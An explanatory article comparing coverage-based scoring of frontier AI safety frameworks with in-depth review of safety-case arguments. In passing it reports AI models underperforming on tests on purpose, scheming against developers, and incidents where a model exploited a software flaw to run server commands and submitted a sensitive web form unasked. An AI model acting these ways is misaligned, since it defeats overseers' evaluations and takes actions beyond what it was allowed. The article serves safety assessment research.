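# Judging AI safety cases by coverage or by quality of argument

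## What is an AI safety case, and what does it mean to judge it by coverage or by depth?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, offshore energy and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to borrow the idea. These developers also publish other safety documents, and outsiders often have to judge how dangerous an AI system is largely from what its developer has written. Some judge these documents by coverage, counting how many of the expected hazards and precautions each one addresses. Others judge them by depth, examining the argument and checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

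A hazard is a condition or capability that could lead to harm, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and it is rarely zero. For example, a nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

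### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published, company-wide policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. The company writes it in advance, typically naming some dangerous capabilities, setting a threshold for each, and listing the safeguards it will add once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California and European Union law now refer to such frameworks.

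A developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report) alongside a particular model. The card gives the model's test results and describes its safeguards.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its current models pose. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic produces one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it runs only internally. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated risk officer approve it. It differs from a system card mostly in trying to reach an overall judgment of risk. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered its models' capabilities together with its security controls and monitoring, and gave an overall rating for each of four catastrophic risks. It rated three of them "very low", with a qualification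 on two, and called the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low but substantially uncertain.

A full safety case concerns one system and one decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The developer writes the case before a major step such as a release, a reviewer (preferably an independent one) examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must show that it kept to its own framework and also justify that framework by explaining why a model that stays below the chosen thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

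In practice, safety cases are not sharply distinct from other safety documents. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, contain numbered claims with evidence under each, much like safety cases, though they cover many models at once.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reduce a safety case to a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and its evidence is that the model failed most of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. That evidence doesn't support the claim until the developer also argues that the tasks include the stages where novices get stuck, and that the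 testers tried as hard to draw out the model's abilities as an attacker would.

The claim about the testers' effort is load-bearing, because if it fails, the conclusion fails too. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. One defeater here would be that the testers used a version of the model trained to refuse such requests, when an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Another would be that the model did badly on purpose.

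This argument, that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, is called an "inability argument". Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a fuller version. They define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They then break the safety claim down into capability red lines that the system must not cross, and support it with evaluation results, expert consultation and outside attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. If the system later improves by more than a fixed amount, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it as sufficient, even for near-term systems.

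Claims in real safety cases also depend on one another. In the February risk report, Anthropic's case on sabotage by its own models includes a claim that its assessment found no dangerous goals in the model, and a separate claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. A reader who rejects the second claim must also discard much of the evidence for the first.

### Where safety cases came from

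Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules for the product. Buhl, Sett and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach, because the rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement offshore, and the practice has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. The safety case therefore began partly as a reaction against checklists, but some safety cases have themselves become bureaucratic exercises that rubber-stamp decisions, a failure engineers call "paper safety".

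Safety cases have a short history in frontier AI. The AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote them into their frameworks. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot "affirmative case" about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic knew of no complete document of this kind from any other frontier developer. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was finding it hard to rule out with confidence that its models had reached a threshold that would make an affirmative case compulsory, and it published a sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety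 cases an "aspirational north star".

Safety cases for frontier AI systems still seem aspirational. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to the traditional method's reliance on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's behaviour varies with the prompt and its risks change with further training. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly build the system first and then argue that testing turned up nothing bad. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and flight tests are one step among many.

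### Counting and probing

A coverage count scores a document by how many items on a fixed list it addresses, with partial credit and weights where the scoring rubric has them. "Coverage" can refer to hazards or to practices. Hazard coverage is about whether the document deals with every hazard, such as cyberattack, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Practice coverage is about whether it mentions every recommended precaution, such as an outside audit, a senior risk officer or a defined limit on acceptable risk. A gap in hazard coverage may mean the developer has overlooked a danger, while a gap in practice coverage means the developer doesn't take a precaution, or perhaps only that the document doesn't mention it.

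A document can do well on coverage and poorly on depth. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Most of the criteria concern practices, and only one concerns which known risks the company covers. Google DeepMind's framework was the only one to cover all four of the risk domains they suggest, but it scored 20% overall, against 34% for Anthropic's. They acknowledge that their method measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets that threshold too high to catch anything.

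A depth review examines whether a document's reasoning and evidence support its main claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced much of the published work of this kind. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk. A coverage count could not have shown this, because the report had a whole section on the topic. Anthropic's own policy provides for both kinds of scrutiny. Outside reviewers assess the "analytical rigor" of a risk report, while a separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not assess substantive outcomes.

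Judging a safety case by depth still involves questions of coverage, though. One of the eight numbered claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right ways for things to go wrong. Anyone probing that claim has to ask whether the company missed any.

To illustrate the contrast, suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release new models. Alder's document has one page on each of ten hazards, and each page contains only a definition, one benchmark score and a statement that the risk is low. Birch's document covers only biological weapons. Its forty pages describe a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without the model, a repeat of the trial with the model's refusals removed, and the ways the result could mislead, with a reply to each.

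On a ten-item hazard list, Alder scores ten and Birch scores one. A reviewer judging by depth ranks Birch first. Alder's benchmarks are multiple-choice quizzes, and Alder has given no reason to think that a low quiz score means a harmless model, so all ten of its conclusions lack support, while Birch's one conclusion is well supported. But Birch's forty careful pages on biology will not help if the model is dangerous in cyberattack, a hazard that Alder has at least noticed. A reader with both the score sheet and the reviewer's notes still could not say with any confidence which model is safer.

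### What a good measure would need

A measure of safety documents should have high inter-rater reliability, meaning that independent assessors of the same material largely agree. Counting leaves less room for disagreement, since it is easier to settle whether a company has named a risk officer than whether its evidence is convincing, but it still requires judgment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, is not always sharp, yet choosing the second doubles a criterion's score. One researcher scored each criterion and others reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show how far people working separately would have agreed. Depth reviews often provide no second judgment to compare. Where Anthropic's policy makes a full outside review compulsory,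 for example, the requirement can be met with a single reviewer.

Assessors can agree on a score that has nothing to do with danger, so their agreement doesn't establish predictive validity. Predictive validity is how well a score or rating forecasts the outcome it is meant to indicate. To test it, a researcher would score a set of documents, wait, and see whether the developers with better scores went on to cause less harm. Nobody has this evidence for frontier AI catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues write that better frameworks could bring a substantial gain in safety "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but that correlation is still in question. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report that argument-based safety cases also have little empirical evidence behind them, even in older industries, although practitioners mostly believe they work.

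The trouble lies in the outcome. Suppose Alder's system meets the limit in the sketch above and causes a catastrophe with a probability of one in ten million per year, while Birch's is ten thousand times worse, at one in a thousand. If the risk stays constant and the years are independent, the chance that Birch gets through a decade without a catastrophe is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 0.990,$$

and for Alder it is about 0.999999. A quiet decade is what anyone should expect from both, so seeing one shifts the odds between them by about 1%. More companies do not rescue the comparison. If twelve developers all ran at Birch's level of risk for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe anywhere would still be about 89%, and the researcher would have twelve scores to correlate with twelve zeros. Direct proof of safety is further off still. After $n$ years without an event, the 95% upper limit on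 the yearly rate is roughly $3/n$, so confirming a rate below one in ten million by observation alone would take some 30 million system-years. AI developers replace their models long before any such record could build up.

Aviation and other industries improved by studying their accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harms would remove that feedback. That leaves smaller events that happen often enough to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Incidents like these are usable data, but they may have different causes from a catastrophe. Developers that search their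 logs carefully and publish what they find will also have longer lists of incidents than those that do neither.

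## How is coverage counted, and how much does the score depend on the rubric?

The simplest way to count coverage is to list some elements and record which documents contain them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does this for twelve developers' safety frameworks without scoring them. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also awards points. For example, a developer can earn a point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. Anthropic received zero on a question about the usage data in its training. Counts like these are easy to check, but a framework with one vague sentence on a topic may get as much credit as one with ten careful pages.

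SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks deals with this by adding partial credit and weights. Each addition requires a decision, and some of those decisions affect the ranking considerably.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal to apply to AI the risk management used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could arise. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

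Each criterion has a checklist, which the scorer compares with the text of the framework. Under one criterion, a company should state the most risk it will accept in each domain, even if it only describes a scenario. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50% because it set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it used the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

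Each criterion is scored on a seven-step scale. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Stelling and colleagues made the steps smaller at the ends because they thought it important to distinguish silence from a bare mention. They also mark down hedged promises, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Where two practices serve the same purpose, such as in-house and external testing of a model, a company can get full marks for doing either.

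The weights are nested. A July 2025 score sheet on these criteria, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, shows the arithmetic. Classifying known risks made up 40% of the risk identification dimension, and covering the risks described in the literature made up half of that. This one criterion was therefore worth

$$0.25 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.05,$$

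or 5% of the total. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5%. Having the right experts on the in-house team that searches for unknown risks was worth only about 1%. The weights reflect the researchers' own view of what matters for managing risk, and no accident record stands behind them.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, while two more checked that the results were consistent across companies. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the team published the score with its reasoning, relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. This openness is probably the best feature of the method. Anyone who thinks Google DeepMind's 10% is unfair can find the passage behind it and dispute the score, and a reader can reject one score while keeping the other 779.

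### What the scores show

Anthropic's framework came first with 34%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company exceeded 50% in any dimension. The study leaves out six other companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done it, so this result does not mean Cohere ranks last in the industry.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, based on what a mature high-risk industry might be expected to do. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it takes a third of the precautions open to an AI developer. The "peer ceiling" is easier to interpret. It is the score of an imaginary company that adopts, for every criterion, the best practice any of the twelve has written down, and it comes to 54%, three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, seemingly because the summary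 puts the ceiling for risk analysis at 28%, which is the best score of any one company, while the detailed results put it at 39%.) The ceiling suggests that much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one company has already written down. In governance, for example, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%.

Counting also helps expose omissions. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A close reader of a single framework might miss these gaps, particularly if every other framework has them too.

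The researchers state the limit of their method in a heading, "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality". But a score of 100% requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking", so scoring near the top of the scale does involve judging the quality of what the company has written. The scorer still cannot judge whether what the company describes would work.

On security against model theft, for example, Amazon scored highest, at 74%, largely because it gave nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI said only that it had "appropriate information security standards", and scored zero. Amazon's account is far more useful to an outsider, and specific claims are easier to hold a company to. But xAI's framework doesn't show whether its actual security is good or terrible, so the zero may understate it. A score can also overstate what a company does,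 because the company may write down a commitment and then break it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### Changing the weights

SaferAI published a score for each dimension, so a reader can rework the ranking. Suppose someone mainly wants to know about technical precautions and leaves governance out, averaging the other three dimensions equally. The top five companies then look like this:

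| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Published overall score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23.3% |

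The text of the frameworks is unchanged, but OpenAI moves into first place. Meta and Google DeepMind tie for third, and G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, falls from third to fifth.

There is a good case against dropping governance altogether, since a promise may be worth little if nobody in the company has the authority to enforce it. But a much smaller change also alters the winner. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic once the weight on governance falls from 25% to below about 19%, and it would be hard to justify choosing 25% over 18%.

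Equal weights also don't give the dimensions equal influence. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, while risk analysis scores range only from 5% to 28%, so governance does more to separate the companies. The wider spread may partly reflect real differences and partly the scoring. A different researcher did the initial scoring for governance, and if that person used more of the scale than the colleague who scored the other dimensions, the effect would be similar to giving governance extra weight. A review that compares companies with one another might not reveal this.

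Either Anthropic or OpenAI comes first however a reader weights the four dimensions. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other companies on all four, and Anthropic scores higher than the remaining company, G42, on all four. The table is decent evidence that these two companies had written the most complete frameworks, but poor evidence about which of them was ahead or about the order of the companies in the middle. Medical researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to sum up the quality of clinical trials in a single number.

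### Other rubrics

Other instruments differ from SaferAI's in what they examine and how much they leave to the grader. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by GovAI researchers (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Graders give the framework a letter on each criterion, from A (the gold standard) to F. Two criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Three more (feasibility, compliance and empowerment) concern whether the company will follow it. The last two are transparency and external scrutiny.

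The rubric from Alaga and colleagues is a scorecard, but it partly judges quality of argument. To grade credibility, for instance, a grader has to look for a clear causal path from the company's threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk, and decide whether the assumptions behind that path are reasonable. A company could adopt every recommended practice and still get a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody can formally verify that it is safe.

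The rubric is hard to apply consistently. "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" lists six limitations, among them that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that few people may be qualified to use the rubric credibly. The paper also leaves the criteria unweighted, though it says they probably don't matter equally. It proposes three ways of applying the rubric: surveys of outside researchers, audits with access to confidential information, and Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Its sample grades are for imaginary frameworks, so they don't show how well graders would agree.

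SaferAI's team expects a framework that scores highly on their 65 criteria to also do well on a broader rubric like this one. That is plausible for transparency and external scrutiny, because SaferAI's criteria reward the same practices. It is less obvious for credibility, because a company that defines its thresholds precisely but sets them far too high would score well on SaferAI's criteria, while a competent grader of credibility should mark it down.

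STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a much narrower standard. It covers how a model report should describe its chemical and biological evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in drawing it up and included a template for developers to fill in. Its purpose is to give outsiders enough detail to assess how rigorous a test was. A report could therefore meet the standard while describing a weak test, but readers would have the detail to see that it was weak. Counting how many of STREAM's requirements a report meets helps an in-depth review more than it competes with one.

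The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these instruments. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect the evidence from company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then grade the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they know.

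Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence and some of the experts' comments, but they can't see how widely the experts disagreed or which indicators decided a grade. SaferAI's weights may be arbitrary, but anybody can change them and see how the scores change.

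Anthropic came first again, with a C+ and a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, a hundredth of a point apart, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index appears to round letter grades down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed the C+ it got in the previous edition by two hundredths of a point.

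The index's content also reflects its makers' views. Information sharing counts for as much as risk assessment, and its ten indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A reader who disagreed with the statement would not want to give points for endorsing it. Such choices probably don't affect Anthropic's first place, since the company leads five of the six domains, but they could matter more lower down, where the gaps are small.

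The experts sometimes comment on the reasoning as well as on whether an item is present. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* recommended that Anthropic explain how each evaluation relates to a particular risk. Counting the evaluations would not have revealed that this step between evidence and claim was missing.

### Why indices disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

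SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each assessment counted. SaferAI looked only at the text of the frameworks. Meta's framework commits more explicitly than Google DeepMind's to working out how a catastrophe could unfold, and says more about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lose marks. Other assessments, as Stelling and colleagues explain, also give credit for things like published safety research and model cards, but SaferAI gives none for either.

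SaferAI kept its scope narrow partly because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in 2022, and SaferAI was unsure whether to credit a practice missing from the current framework. Large companies also publish more, which could win them credit for volume alone. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to learn what a company has committed to do. The wider scope, though uneven, would better show how much safety work a company actually does.

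Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement each other because they measure different things. This is fair but doesn't explain everything. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the experts also graded safety frameworks as a separate domain. They gave Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework a C+ and Meta's July framework a D+, a full letter apart, whereas SaferAI had scored the two companies almost the same. The domain follows SaferAI's own breakdown of risk management, so a difference in scope can't explain much of this disagreement. More likely, the experts weighed the same practices differently or judged some commitments to be worth more than others.

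Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings was not very secure. The line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" is blurred. Under the weights in the July 2025 score sheet, moving a company up from the first to the second on coverage of known risks would add 25 points to a criterion worth 5%, or 1.25 points to its total. That would be enough to put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

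### Comparing scores over time

One of the main arguments for counting is that a fixed rubric should let readers see whether companies improve. A depth review of a new document usually raises new questions, so two reviews a year apart may have little in common. With a fixed rubric, readers can compare a company's scores for an item such as internal audit across both years.

The rubrics have not stayed entirely fixed. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) records that SaferAI's score for Meta rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025. In the December study it was 21%. Part of the change since 2024 may come from the method, because the 2024 assessment covered all of a company's public documents and the December one covered only its framework. The scoring can also drift. Anthropic led OpenAI in risk identification by 28% to 27% on the July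 score sheet, but OpenAI led by 32% to 26% in December. Neither company had issued a new framework in between, so the reversal probably came from rescoring.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable, and 35 of the 37 in the Summer 2026 edition come from the previous one. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both fall under current harms, and one expert is new to the panel. These changes should be too small to explain large movements, such as xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh. But they could easily explain why OpenAI fell two hundredths short of its old grade.

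Companies revise their safety policies faster than researchers can rate them. SaferAI's 34% is for the policy Anthropic published in May 2025. According to GovAI, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's summer grades for safety frameworks use evidence up to 3 June 2026. SaferAI supplied some of that evidence, but the panel did the grading. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The order at the top matches SaferAI's from 2025, and Google DeepMind is still ahead of Meta, but by a third of a grade instead of a whole grade.

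## How is the depth of a safety argument examined?

A reviewer has to find the argument before judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In many safety documents, the argument is spread across pages of prose and leaves out steps the writer took for granted. Safety engineers therefore redraw it as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that people who disagree can point to the branch they dispute.

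### Drawing the argument

Engineers mostly write safety arguments in one of two notations, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN is widespread. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in GSN.

Birch, the imaginary developer with forty pages on biological weapons, could set out its argument in CAE as follows. The top claim is that Birch's model, as offered in its public chat service, does not give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Three subclaims sit underneath:

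- In a trial, novices who had the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices who did not.
- The tasks included every stage of the laboratory work at which novices usually fail.
- The version of the model in the trial was at least as helpful as any version an attacker could get.

The argument step linking the subclaims to the top claim is that if the most helpful version of the model makes no difference at any of the difficult stages, it will make no difference to a real attempt. Each subclaim also has its own evidence. The evidence for the claim about the tasks might be interviews with biologists who have taught beginners, along with a short argument that these biologists would know where beginners fail.

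GSN uses different labels for the same tree. A claim is called a goal, an argument step is called a strategy, and a piece of evidence is called a solution. A GSN diagram can also include context boxes, where Birch might define a novice as someone with no university training in biology.

A developer can leave out the argument in either notation. Feakins and colleagues object that one published CAE framework gives only evidence, and no argument, for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

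### Assurance 2.0, step by step

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for building and checking these trees. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which a developer reaches after dealing with every credible doubt that could change the decision. The reviewer can also stop at that point. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits the assessment into the logic of the argument, the probabilities, the search for objections and the remaining risks.

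In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method as external reviewers of an AI company's safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and much of the practical advice below comes from them.

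The reviewer first establishes what the top claim covers by specifying the harm, the system, the setting and a date or event after which the claim expires. Each of these can be ambiguous. "The model" may mean the bare model or the model with web search, memory and software tools, and "internal deployment" at Google could mean one laboratory or some 185,000 employees. Birch's claim covers its public chat service, so it doesn't apply to business customers who retrain the model on their own data. The claim should also expire when Birch gives the model a new tool.

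Next, the reviewer checks that each set of subclaims is enough for its parent. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the parent must be true. In current practice many steps are inductive, meaning that the subclaims support the parent without guaranteeing it. Birch's main step is inductive because all three subclaims could be true while the model helps novices obtain restricted materials, which the trial never tested. To close the gap, Birch needs a side claim, which states a condition that the step depends on, in this case that laboratory work is the only part of the project where the model could make a difference. The side claim needs evidence of its own. If Birch has none yet, it can enter a placeholder such as "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

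An argument that takes hazards one at a time needs a side claim that the list is complete. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that two hazards require at least three cases, because both may occur together. It also says that side claims are often the main source of remaining doubt. Insisting on deduction makes that doubt visible to a reviewer but doesn't remove it.

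The next step is to search for defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, Birch's novices may have had two days in the laboratory, whereas a real attacker could take six months. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an outside trial in which novices with the model did much better. For each defeater, Birch has to show that it is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it, and keep a record either way.

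People who build a safety case for their own system tend to notice what favours it. One remedy is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is not safe. A countercase is easier to establish because one strong defeater is enough, whereas the original case holds only if every defeater fails. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues built three countercases. They also had every reviewer write down doubts alone before the group met, so that the first person to speak would not determine what the group discussed.

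### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence is what one would expect if the claim were true. They also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose Birch claims that its model cannot help a novice, and the evidence is that the model failed a test of laboratory planning. A harmless model would fail this test 95% of the time. A dangerous model would fail it 60% of the time, because the testers used a version trained to refuse such requests. An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim should end up at

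$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61.$$

The result fits the claim very well and yet moves the assessor by only 11 points. Now suppose the testers strip out the refusals and work hard on their prompts, so that a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time. If the model still fails, confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 0.90.$$

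A system card might use the same words, "the model failed the test", for a weak test and a better one. Failing the better test is stronger evidence of safety because a dangerous model would probably have passed it.

The ratio of the two likelihoods is about 1.6 for the weak test and 9.5 for the strong one. The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of this ratio. Another popular measure divides the difference between the likelihoods by their sum, which gives 0.23 for the weak test and 0.81 for the strong one. On both measures, worthless evidence scores zero and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

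Running several weak tests is a poor substitute for running a good one. If Birch ran three of the weak tests and they were independent, three failures would raise confidence from 50% to about 80%. But if the model failed all three because it refused to answer, the second and third results would add almost nothing. A coverage count based on the number of evaluations would still include all three.

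Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually want assessors to write down these probabilities. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence. They give the example of engineers who had checked their procedure for judging test results only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check is no evidence about the new parts.

### Recording the doubts that remain

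Some doubts remain after all this. A system built to tolerate one failed sensor may have two fail, and a human reviewer may miss something. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts by the risk they carry. A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable limit by itself, so the developer has to treat it as a defeater and fix it. A minor doubt falls below the limit, but many together might exceed it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be tolerable when a hundred would not be. Minor doubts count as manageable if the developer can show that their number and combined severity stay under the limit. Negligible doubts would not matter even if there were many of them.

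The developer can accept manageable and negligible doubts if someone does so knowingly and records the decision. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends that the evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether the system should go into use. A later reader can check that statement against what happened more easily than a collection of comments.

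### Adding up confidence

Even when every part of an argument looks strong, the whole may not be. Suppose a conclusion needs five subclaims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. Each subclaim has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these chances never overlap, so the probability that all five subclaims hold is only guaranteed to be at least

$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75.$$

If the subclaims are independent, it is

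$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If each subclaim has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true could be as high as 95%, provided they are either all true or all false. With twenty subclaims, that probability falls to 36% if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that the developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, this depended on detecting a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), updating the safety case within five days (81%) and taking the system offline within one more day (56%). Each estimate assumed that the earlier stages had worked, so multiplying them is the correct way to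 combine them, and gives about 22% confidence in the claim.

Elsewhere it can be badly wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby once used the worst-case sum and the product throughout, but they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims relate to one another. The choice matters a great deal, as their example of three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% shows:

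| How the three subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, nothing known about overlap | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each is an independent check on the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

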